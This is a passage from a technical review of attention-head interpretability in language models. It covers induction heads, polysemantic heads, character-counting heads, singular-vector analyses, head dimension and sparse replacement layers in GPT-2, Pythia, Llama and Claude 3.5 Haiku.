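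Induction heads can differ in how many tokens must repeat before they attend strongly. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two induction heads in GPT-2 small, L5H1 and L5H5. When a single token repeated, L5H5 put about 0.7 of its attention weight on the token that had followed the earlier occurrence, while L5H1 put less than 0.3 there. When two or more tokens in a row repeated, L5H1's weight rose above 0.7.

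They also took real texts in which at least two tokens repeated and replaced one of the earlier tokens so that only the last one still matched. L5H1's average weight on the target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5's was still 0.43 after the change. L5H1's attention to a token therefore depends on at least two tokens before it.

In a large model, the match can involve more than repeated words. Kamath and colleagues traced both steps of induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt about Aunt Sally. The heads that carried "Aunt" to "Sally" matched a feature for first names with a feature for titles that precede names. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the later "Mary" attended to "Sue" because "Sue" had followed "Mary" and, independently, because both words were part of an aunt's name. A sharp attention row can therefore be the sum of several matches.

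To stop the model from repeating "Sally", the researchers altered roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to do so. If so, the effect of removing one induction head would understate what that head normally contributes.

### Matching on sound or meaning

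The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" is a fuzzy induction head. It follows the same steps as a literal induction head, except that its QK circuit matches words by sound. It also does literal induction, for example attending from the end of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match words with opposite meanings, match "aunt" with "uncle", and match the first items of two lists.

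The usual reading still applies to the "gleam" example with a small change, because the feature that explains the attention is a sound rather than a word. But automatic searches can miss such heads. The induction score counts only attention to literal repeats, and Luger and colleagues note that it doesn't track the fuzzier matching that begins in the middle layers.

### A sharp head with three behaviours

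Researchers first studied one of Haiku's early heads for its part in measuring the width of a line of text. When Luger and colleagues looked at it on ordinary text, they found three behaviours:

- **Line breaks:** the head attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model compute the width of the line.
- **Years:** the model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
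- **Long words:** the head attends from a later part of a word to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The head does three unrelated things, and researchers call such a head polysemantic. It attends to a particular earlier token in each case, so its three functions can't be inferred from the concentration of its weights.

Luger and colleagues also checked whether the head processed all these tokens in the same way, in which case the three behaviours might really be one. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs, and plotted each set along the few directions in which it varied most. The queries, keys and outputs each separated into clusters that matched the behaviours. They treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect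 attention.

One head can do several jobs because its output has many dimensions. It can write information about years in one direction and about words in another, and later parts of the model can read the two separately. A single neuron in a perceptron writes along only one direction, so the model needs other neurons to help distinguish its meanings.

Researchers can identify a head's behaviour without knowing its exact rule. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. This limit was not apparent from the attention patterns or the features. As a stronger test of the three behaviours, they propose replacing the head with three heads that each perform one behaviour and checking whether together they reproduce the original output. Nobody has yet done this for this head.

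### One behaviour or many

Another head in Haiku helps answer multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. At the point where the model gives its answer, the head's query contained a feature representing that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. That feature matched a "correct answer" feature at option B, and the OV circuit copied the label "B". They tested the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature at B and adding it to a wrong option.

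On ordinary text, the head's strongest examples included classifying the sentiment of a sentence and continuing a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. The same plots that had separated the line-width head's behaviours showed one continuous cloud for this head.

In each example, a key-side feature marked some content as relevant, a query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied it. The features differed between examples, but some that were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream were close together after the head's key matrix acted on them, as if the head treated them as the same. The nearest neighbours of the line-width head's year features were all about years.

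Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, repeating earlier content that is about to be needed. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and have no description of the head precise enough to test. If they are right, the head selects a token for one reason, but no single feature in the residual stream represents that reason.

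Evidence also suggests that a "correct answer" feature is not the general explanation of how models answer such questions. An analysis of Llama 3 models, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, compares prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. When the options come first, the causal mask prevents the model from using the question while it processes them, so it generally cannot mark the correct one at those tokens. Yet models that scored above 90% in both formats used nearly the same heads for both.

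This is a reason not to infer why a head attends to an option from the fact that it does. It doesn't refute the finding in Haiku, which is a different model. The analysis also covers only heads that contribute directly to the answer, and it notes that the same heads could use different mechanisms in the two formats.

### When the attended word is only a location

The head that attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" mostly attends from and to names of places, people and teams, and it tends to attend to the item that doesn't belong. From "Madrid", for instance, it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid.

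Luger and colleagues tested this on 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", in which one of the five cities was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country name attended more to that city than to any of the other four.

This happens because the QK circuit makes a country dissimilar to its own cities. In the residual stream, they are slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key matrices have acted on them, the similarity is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. The foreign city therefore doesn't need a high score. If it scores 3 higher than each of the four matching cities, it gets 0.83 of the weight that the five cities share. Attention in such a row is sharp mostly because the matching cities have low scores.

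The word "a" carried features for Zambia because an earlier head had copied them there from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, reduced the attention weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.10, almost as much as replacing it with "Zambia" had.

The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, which is higher than for Zambia, as the pattern predicts, but much lower than for Ivory Coast. A mismatch between countries therefore explains only part of the original weight. Luger and colleagues also found many texts in which they could not tell whether the head followed the pattern.

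Still, the experiment shows that the attended token can be just the location of a feature rather than the feature itself. More generally, Lee and colleagues say that high attention scores arise when features in the query and key align in a small subspace, and these features need not concern the word at the attended position.

### Broad averages that carry a specific feature

Heads with spread weights are also more varied than the usual reading suggests. To see what they compute, it helps to separate the effect of position from the effect of content. Suppose that each key is the sum of a content part and a position part, k_j = e_j + p_j. The exponentiated score then splits into a product:

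exp(q·k_j / √d_k) = exp(q·p_j / √d_k) × exp(q·e_j / √d_k)

If we normalise the position factors to sum to 1, we get the head's positional kernel:

π_j = exp(q·p_j / √d_k) / Σ_l exp(q·p_l / √d_k)

The kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token had the same content. Content raises or lowers each weight relative to the kernel.

GPT-2 small adds a learned position vector to each token, so the split is nearly exact in its first layer. The kernels there have three common shapes. L0H7's concentrates on the last few tokens, L0H9's declines slowly with distance, and L0H5's is nearly even over the whole text.

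Six heads in the first layer have similar, slowly declining kernels, and content has a fairly weak effect on their weights. They act as local averages that give somewhat more weight to recent words. Because their kernels are so similar, we can add their outputs together. Their combined effect on a neuron in the following perceptron is approximately

Σ_j π_j g(x_j)

where g(x_j) depends only on the token at position j. Each word in effect casts a vote, and the neuron receives the weighted total.

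One such neuron distinguishes British from American English. British spellings and references count in favour and American ones count against. Suppose a 100-token text contains four British spellings worth +10 each, one American spelling worth −10, and 95 neutral words. With even weights, the weighted sum is 0.3, and removing any one British spelling lowers it only to 0.2. The head group thus helps compute the variety of English, a feature of the whole text that the model could not reliably get by selecting one token.

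The approximation treats the softmax denominator as constant within a type of text, which can be off by about 25% for some of these heads. A head with a broad kernel can also attend narrowly. Two of the six heads, L0H2 and L0H10, are among those listed in the mean-field ranking of GPT-2's heads as attending to the current token itself. The analysis above used the common word "the" as the query, and with a rarer word, a match in content can outweigh the kernel.

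### Counting characters with attention weights

In some heads, the amount of attention itself carries information. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, how many are left, and whether the next word fits, but the tokens it receives don't come with character counts.

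They explain the counting with a simplified head. At the start of a line, the head gives all its weight to the preceding line break, whose value is zero. Each token after the line break then receives a fixed weight α, so after j tokens the line break keeps a weight of 1 − αj. The tokens' values all point in the same direction, and the length of each value is proportional to the number of characters in its token. The head's output is therefore proportional to α times the number of characters in the line so far.

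With α = 0.05 and tokens of four characters, the head behaves as follows.

| Tokens since the line break | Weight on the line break | Effective token count | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 15.2 | 3.2 |

This head performs the same computation throughout each line, counting by shifting its attention weights from concentrated to spread. Under the usual reading, that shift would mean that the head selects a token at the start of the line and averages over context by the end. Averaging the head's entropy over a text would hide the shift, which is the one thing that varies systematically.

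The simplified head can only count up to 20 tokens. Haiku uses several heads that start to spread their weight at different points. Its head L0H1, for example, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens and then spreads its weight over the previous four to eight. Gurnee and colleagues describe what it writes in each case:

- If all the weight is on the line break, the line must be short, so the head writes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters.
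- If none of the weight is on the line break, the line has about eight tokens of about five characters, so it writes an estimate of 40. It lowers this estimate if the attended tokens are short and raises it if they are long.
- If the weight is divided, it writes a mixture of the two.

The line break resembles an attention sink because the head attends to it by default. But a head that attends to a do-nothing sink adds almost nothing, whereas attending to the line break gives later layers the information that the line has just begun.

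Each of these first-layer heads gives a crude estimate of the character count, but the sum of five heads' outputs predicts it much better, with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the character count with the line width. In the residual stream, the vectors for the two quantities have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The QK circuit of a boundary head rotates them so that a count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full. One head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line.

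Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that represent the character count, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count's vector with the average vector for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place.

They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place where a line count might restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few most disruptive strings were mostly related to code, and strings that diverted more attention generally disrupted the prediction more.

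The mechanism may not extend to every kind of counting. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar searched three smaller models for similar representations of bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found such representations where the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens, but not where it had to combine information from many positions or extract meaning.

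### An audit of every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues estimated how common polysemantic heads are by inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate each vector as a sum of a few of those directions.

For each layer, they joined the outputs of the 12 heads, before the output matrix, into one vector z with 768 entries. The autoencoder approximates it as

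z ≈ Σ_m f_m d_m + b

Here d_m is the direction of feature m, f_m is how active the feature is on the current token, and b is a constant. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer.

Each direction d_m consists of 12 slices of 64 entries, one for each head. The length of a slice shows how much of the feature comes from that head:

share of head h in feature m = ‖d_{m,h}‖ / Σ_l ‖d_{m,l}‖

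If a feature came equally from all 12 heads, each would have a share of 0.08. For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features in which it had the largest share and looked at the texts that activated them most. A head counted as a possible single-task head only if all ten features were closely related. Fourteen heads met this standard, and the other 130 (90%) seem to do at least two different things.

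Kissane and colleagues checked one of the 130 heads, L10H2, without using the autoencoder. Its features had suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in a text and completes web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads in that layer one at a time. Removing L10H2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

The judgement behind the 90% can be wrong in either direction. Ten features are a small sample, so a head with one dominant task and several rare ones could pass as having one task. A head with one general task can also be counted as having several. All ten features of L5H10 track the kind of text in the input, but the kinds are unrelated, so the head counted as polysemantic. Someone else might have said that its single task is to track context. The standard was also strict, as another eight heads were excluded because one or two of their ten features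 didn't fit. Including those heads would raise the share of single-task heads from 10% to 15%.

The autoencoder also introduces a bias because, as Luger and colleagues point out, it represents each feature as one direction and so splits behaviours whose output varies. A copying induction head writes something different for every token it copies, and the autoencoders learned hundreds of separate features such as "'board' comes next by induction". These features are easy to group together, but the same method could easily make a head like the answer-selection head, whose common template took much more work to find, appear to do many tasks.

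The dictionaries are also imperfect, with between 60% and 97% of features interpretable in samples of 30 per layer. The method covers only what heads write, not why they attend where they do. The audit is good evidence that polysemantic heads are common in GPT-2 small, but the share depends on how broadly one defines a task.

Having a single task doesn't make a head sharp either. L1H5, one of the 14 candidates, attends from a word to other words in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse" or from "red" to "green" and "blue", but not to the word itself. If the text contains no other words in the category, it attends to the opening marker. The head follows the same rule throughout, but its effective token count depends on how many related words the text contains.

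Polysemantic heads also make removal tests harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng note that removing such a head disrupts all its functions at once, so the test shows that the head matters but not which function was responsible for the effect. They add that the problem appears to get worse in larger models.

### How researchers choose heads

Apart from the audit, these studies focus on heads that were likely to be easy to understand. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model performs consistently well, because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer. Luger and colleagues often start from heads with extreme scores, and they picked the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how many sharp heads extract a single feature or how many broad heads compute something specific.

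A close study of a single head can still refute a general rule, since one well-tested exception is enough. The counting heads show that spread attention can do more than summarise, even if few other heads work that way.

A study of one task is also weak evidence about the rest of a head's behaviour. Kamath and colleagues say their labels describe a head's role on the prompt they studied, and that they generally expect it to have other roles elsewhere. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises names such as "induction head" more broadly, arguing that a list of separate types hides how heads are related and doesn't suit heads with several functions.

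Most of the feature-level explanations also cover only one pair of tokens at a time. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues say they would miss such a rule because it depends on competition between tokens. The induction heads that fall back on the first token suggest that such rules exist, but nobody knows how common they are.

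In the most convincing case studies, researchers used their explanation of a head to predict its behavior on texts they had not used to form that explanation. The tests with foreign-city sentences and "@@" insertions did this, and either test could have failed. The answer-selection head has not yet been tested this way, because its description is still too vague for researchers to predict which tokens it should attend to in a new text.

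## The rank of a head's weights, scores and outputs

Low rank can also suggest that a head is a feature extractor, regardless of how sharply it attends. For example, the simplified head that counts characters has an OV map of rank 1, so it writes a single feature however widely it spreads its attention.

### Maps with one dominant direction

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

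W = Σ_k σ_k u_k r_kᵀ

The σ_k are the singular values. The singular vectors u_k have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same goes for the r_k. If one singular value of W_OV is much larger than the rest, we can keep only its piece, and the head's output becomes

o_i ≈ σ (Σ_j a_ij r·x_j) u

The head measures how far each token's vector extends along r, averages the results using its attention weights, and writes the average along u.

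Suppose that W_OV = σurᵀ, where r represents French words and σ is 1. In the text "the café on the rue", r·x_j is 3 for "café", 2 for "rue" and 0 for the other words. An attention row that selects "café" writes 3u, and one that averages over all five words writes 1u. Their effective token counts are 1 and 5, but both extract how French the input is, from one word in the first case and averaged over the text in the second. If W_OV had many equal singular values instead, the selecting row would pass on everything the head can read from "café", and the averaging row would pass on the average of what it can read from all five words.

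A QK map with one dominant direction responds to one feature of the current token and one feature of the attended token:

s_ij ≈ σ (u·x_i)(r·x_j) / √d_k

The sharpness of the row then depends on the current token, so the same one-feature map can select a token, average over all of them, or avoid one. Suppose r·x_j is 1 for the last of four tokens and 0 for the others, and let c be the product of the remaining factors, σ(u·x_i)/√d_k. If c is 4, the last token gets 0.95 of the weight. If c is 0, every token gets 0.25. If c is −4, the last token gets 0.006 and the others get 0.33 each.

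### Weights, scores and outputs in trained models

Trained heads rarely have such simple weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's heads on the assumption that every weight matrix spans 64 dimensions, which they then checked. All the query, key, value and output matrices had an ordinary rank of 64, and their mean spectral effective rank was relatively close to 64. Some heads had a noticeably lower effective rank, particularly in the output matrix.

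A product of two matrices can have a lower spectral effective rank than either factor if both stretch the same directions most. Squaring diag(10, 1) lowers it from 1.4 to 1.06. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) measures the effective rank of the product W_QK directly, and of the score matrix it produces on 256-token passages from writers such as Dickens and Darwin. Lee subtracted each row's mean from the scores, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. Effective rank in this paper is the number of singular values needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares, which differs from the entropy-based measure. The table gives the median over heads.

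| Model | Head dimension | Components for 90%, W_QK | Components for 90%, scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

In GPT-2 small, the largest component holds 72% of the variation in a typical head's scores but only 5% of the variation in its weights. Lee slightly exaggerates in calling the spectrum of the weights flat. If all the singular values were equal, reaching 90% of the variation would take 58 of 64 components, or 116 of 128. The weights need fewer, so some directions hold more of the variation than others.

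The scores need so few components because a passage of text uses only a small part of what the head could compare. Lee concludes that the useful directions change with every context, so no fixed reduction of the weights can capture them. The counts don't test this, because ten directions that stayed the same in every passage would give the same counts. A head that used the same few directions everywhere would be a specialist, while one that used different directions on different texts would probably be polysemantic. The measured matrices also include scores for later tokens, which the causal mask hides, so almost half of their entries don't affect the models' attention.

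A head whose scores have only a few components can still attend to many tokens. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, measured how the key side of each component spreads over positions in 16 models. On texts of 512 tokens, a concentration index averaged 3.2, compared with about 3 for a random vector and 512 for a vector confined to one position. A typical component therefore raises or lowers the scores of many tokens.

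The small components also matter more to attention than their share of the variation suggests, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. When Lee kept only the ten largest components, 15 to 23% of the attention in a typical row moved to different tokens, depending on the model. With 40 components, 3 to 7% moved.

The best measurements of output rank are for whole layers. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million output vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted their mean. The spectral effective rank was about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for perceptron outputs and the residual stream. They then removed each kind of vector from the model and restored its largest components step by step. Recovering 99% of the lost performance took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention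 outputs, 95.3% for perceptron outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

This is low rank only by comparison. The model has 4,096 dimensions, so 39.1% is about 1,600. If each of the layer's 32 heads wrote along a single direction, their outputs would span at most 32 dimensions. To span 1,600, the heads must write along at least 50 directions each on average. The average head therefore writes far more than one feature over millions of tokens, even if it writes only a few on any one text.

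Wang and colleagues trace part of the loss of rank to the output matrix, which shrinks some directions much more than others. They suggest that this happens because the heads' output directions overlap. For example, two heads that can each write to two directions, but share one, can together write to only three.

### When features line up with singular vectors

A head whose weights have nearly full rank could still contain maps that each handle a single feature. If each singular vector represented a feature, a head with 64 of them would consist of 64 small feature detectors, and decomposing its weights would reveal them all without running the model on any text.

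In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for such detectors in GPT-2 small. They learned a mask that kept as few singular directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. One task used prompts such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", which should continue with "Jerry". On this task, the model had an accuracy of 0.70 with about 9% of the directions in its heads and perceptrons, compared with 0.79 for the full model. On a task about gendered pronouns, about 3% of the directions gave 0.75, compared with 0.77. On a third task, comparing numbers, the reduced model's exact-match score was only 0.33.

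In the OV maps and perceptrons, the remaining directions still carried information, but it came from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. The kept directions are therefore the ones that distinguish the two prompts, and the model may need many others to process the sentence at all.

Ahmad and colleagues also examined L9H6, a head known to matter for the first task. Its seventh direction separated names (average +3.5) from actions (average −4.4). Its twenty-eighth responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention ("Kevin" scored 5.2, then 2.1). The direction with the largest singular value responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to later ones, whatever the first token was. A head's dominant direction can thus detect the usual attention sink, while directions with smaller singular values carry the more informative features. Applying the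 learned mask also preserved behaviour better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) describe when features and singular vectors should line up. They trained a small model to store 20 features in 10-entry vectors, and trained a head to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The trained head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors matched the two features.

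Their main theorem describes what such a head learns. Let x_1 be the query-side feature that should trigger attention, and let X be the matrix whose columns are all the features that can appear in the query token. After training, W_QK has rank 1, and its query-side singular vector is

u ∝ (XXᵀ)⁻¹ x_1

The same formula gives the key-side vector. If the features spread equally in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and u points along x_1. Otherwise the inverse turns u away from features that resemble x_1. For example, if the only two features are x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the formula gives u = (0.8, −0.6). This vector has a similarity of 0.8 with x_1 and 0 with x_2. The singular vector is the best detector for the feature, and its direction can differ from the feature's own.

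A head can detect several features this way only if they are nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other. In the small model, the features became nearly perpendicular during training. With 20 pairs of features in 50 dimensions, all the pairs lined up with singular vectors. In a run with four pairs, the strongest lined up first, and the next feature then shifted to become perpendicular to it.

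Because a language model's features aren't directly visible, Franco and colleagues tested the prediction that if features line up with singular vectors and only a few relevant features are present, only a few terms in the decomposed score should be large. For heads that earlier work had linked to the Jerry-and-Mary task, they decomposed the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to account for this difference. When they rotated the singular vectors at random and left the singular values unchanged, the terms were no longer sparse. The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so the spectral effective rank of W_QK, which depends only on the sizes of the singular values, is a poor indicator of which directions a head uses on a given text.

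The count of one to four may be too low because it is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, and positive and negative terms outside that set can cancel. If the terms are 3, 2, −1 and −1, the total is 3 and the first term alone reaches it, although all four affect the score.

A more basic problem is that singular vectors are unique only when the singular values differ. If two singular values are equal, any rotation within the plane of their singular vectors gives an equally valid decomposition, and Lee's measurements show that neighbouring values in real heads are often close. The random-rotation test is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the actual singular vectors are better than arbitrary ones.

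Some singular vectors may also follow directions that many features share, and so not represent any single feature. Franco and colleagues tested this in the small model. With features as unevenly spread as in GPT-2, the average similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. When a head had more relevant features than dimensions, some features had to share directions, but most singular vectors still matched one feature. However, some heads in Pythia did not give sparse terms, and all the heads tested came from one well-studied task.

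### How head dimension limits selection

The number of dimensions in a head's queries and keys limits which token it can pick. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, studied this with a nearest-neighbour search. Given a query y and candidates x_1 to x_N, all vectors of length 1 with d entries, the task is to return the candidate closest to y. Since

‖x_j − y‖² = 2 − 2 x_j·y

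the closest candidate is the one with the highest dot product. One head with d-dimensional queries and keys can solve the task for any number of candidates. Its W_QK is a large multiple of the identity, which makes the softmax sharp, and its W_OV is the identity, which copies the winner.

A head with fewer dimensions uses only part of each candidate vector. Suppose the query is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the candidates are (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), and the head uses only the first two entries. It computes dot products of 0.4 and 0.3 and selects the first candidate. The full dot products are 0.1 and 0.7, so the second candidate is the correct choice.

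Adding more heads hardly helps, because each head uses only a few directions and the answer depends equally on all directions. Amsel and colleagues prove, using only two candidates, that the number of rank-r heads needed for a relative squared error of ε grows at least as fast as (d/r)^(1/ε). At high accuracy, this number is exponential in d unless r is close to d.

A random head of rank 1 picks the right one of two candidates slightly more than half the time, so a majority vote among many such heads would usually be right. But the layer only adds the heads' outputs, which produces a mixture of the candidates. A second layer can count the votes if the tokens carry extra labels, and the number of heads then grows only as a power of d. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no fixed model with low-rank heads can do this for every number of candidates.

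In experiments with 64 dimensions and 16 points, the target was the farthest point, since each point is its own nearest neighbour. A single layer with one full-rank head learned the task, while 128 heads of rank 32 failed despite having 64 times as many parameters. In the one-layer models that succeeded, W_QK was almost exactly a negative multiple of the identity, so all of its singular values were nearly equal. The head therefore has a spectral effective rank close to the maximum of 64, even though it selects very sharply. It doesn't count as a feature extractor by the one-feature standard, because it compares every direction at once.

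The theorem limits which token a head can select, not how sharply it attends to that token. Amsel and colleagues cite an earlier result that a rank of about log n is enough to represent any sparse attention pattern over n tokens. Their points are also spread evenly over all directions, whereas Lee's score matrices suggest that a passage of real text uses only a few. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that splitting a layer into many heads reduces interference between features when a model has many more features than dimensions, as long as the heads don't become too small.

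*Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, the published version of the theorem, stresses that in practice adding heads can severely reduce accuracy on some tasks. Standard implementations divide a fixed number of dimensions among the heads, so adding heads makes each one narrower.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* tests this trade-off in language models trained from scratch. The table shows average scores out of 100 for models with 0.6 billion parameters on tasks that mostly require finding information in texts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. The last two models have slightly more parameters than the others.

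| Query and key dimensions | Value dimensions | Heads per full-attention layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 16 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 256 | 8 | 35.5 |
| 512 | 512 | 4 | 41.2 |
| 512 | 128 | 8 | 37.8 |
| 128 | 512 | 8 | 31.3 |

Widening the values alone gained nothing, while widening the queries and keys gained more than six points. This fits the idea that narrow heads have trouble finding the right token, and that wider values don't help if they miss it. Scores varied between the three training runs of each model, with a standard deviation of up to 8 points. At 3 billion parameters, with one run per model, going from 128 to 512 dimensions raised the score from 35.9 to 50.9. Short tasks that didn't need retrieval showed no clear effect.

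Sharper attention doesn't account for the whole gain. The models with 128 dimensions had higher attention entropy, but those with 256 and 512 had similar entropies and their scores still differed by almost six points. The gain also doesn't come mainly from learning better attention weights on long texts. In one test, the query, key, value and output matrices stayed frozen during the long-text stage of training while the rest of the model trained. The score rose by 7.4 points with 512 dimensions and not at all with 128. Unfreezing the matrices added about two points in each case. Wider heads seem to help other parts of the model adapt, which the nearest-neighbour theorem doesn't cover.

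### Features spread over several heads

So far, each feature has belonged to one head. But a layer adds up its heads' outputs, so several heads can also produce a feature together. Suppose that two heads write along the same direction. Head 1 splits its weight equally between "cat" and "sat", and its OV map multiplies what it reads by 2. Head 2 gives all its weight to "sat" and multiplies by −1. If f(word) is the amount of the feature at a word, the sum is

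2 × (0.5 f(cat) + 0.5 f(sat)) − f(sat) = f(cat)

The two heads select "cat" only together, and one of them doesn't attend to it. An effective token count for either head would give the wrong idea of what the pair extracts.

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one rule for moving information can involve several heads, and that one head can take part in several rules. The name is an analogy with a vector that represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier, purpose-built small model in which two heads together carried out five rules.

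Some of the evidence from language models comes from *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic report of preliminary results by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues. They trained a network with 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer. Each feature's attention pattern was a weighted combination of the real heads' patterns, and the weights could be negative. When they limited each feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also attended more often between apparently unrelated tokens.

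Features may even span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on value vectors from two layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with a separate autoencoder for each layer. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same error. However, they chose the two layers with the clearest induction heads, so some of this reduction could come from the two layers independently performing the same function.

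### Replacing heads with simpler ones

If a layer's heads mix several rules, one remedy is to train a substitute layer with many more heads, each simple enough to carry out only one. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with what they call an attention replacement layer. It learned to reproduce the original layer's outputs, with a penalty on each head of the form

(sum of singular values of W_QK × sum of singular values of W_OV)^β, with β between ½ and 1

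A calculation shows why β has to be in this range. Suppose all the nonzero singular values are 1 and β is 0.75. Ten unrelated rules that each link one word to another have a total penalty of 10 as ten heads of rank 1, but 100^0.75, or about 32, as one head of rank 10, so splitting them lowers the penalty. An induction head that can match any of ten features and copy any of ten others also has a penalty of about 32. Splitting it into 100 heads of rank 1, one for each combination, would raise the total penalty to 100.

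The replacement layer produced heads for specific word-to-word rules and some that appeared to perform induction, but the results were messy. The researchers couldn't solve some training problems, had trouble scaling to large numbers of heads, and had no clear measure for comparing versions. They still think the approach could work, though not easily.

He and colleagues had more success with a less ambitious design, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Every Lorsa head has an OV map of rank 1, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction, like the head that measured French words. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of a layer, and only the 64 with the largest outputs are active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads of a layer, and 128 are active at each token.

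Many Lorsa heads have narrow functions, such as induction for the word "you", induction for last names, or completing abbreviations. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in Llama respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In other heads, every later token in a sentence attends to earlier words on one topic, such as the presidency. In automated scoring, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties in 24 comparisons.

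About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads, which directly supports attention superposition. The "you" head, for instance, is split almost equally between two induction heads in the same layer of Pythia. Most Lorsa heads, however, correspond mainly to one original head.

The simplification works only on the output side. When He and colleagues reduced the dimensions of the Lorsa heads' queries and keys, the imitation became much worse. They therefore kept the original 64 or 128 dimensions and let groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share a QK circuit. Each group is nearly an ordinary head whose output directions switch on and off separately. Most Lorsa heads also never become active. Wang and colleagues connect this inactivity to the low rank of attention outputs, because a randomly initialised direction often falls where the layer writes almost nothing. In autoencoders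 with a million features, initialising the features in directions the layer uses cut the inactive share from 87% to below 1%. Wang and colleagues report that the same method reduces inactive units in replacement layers.

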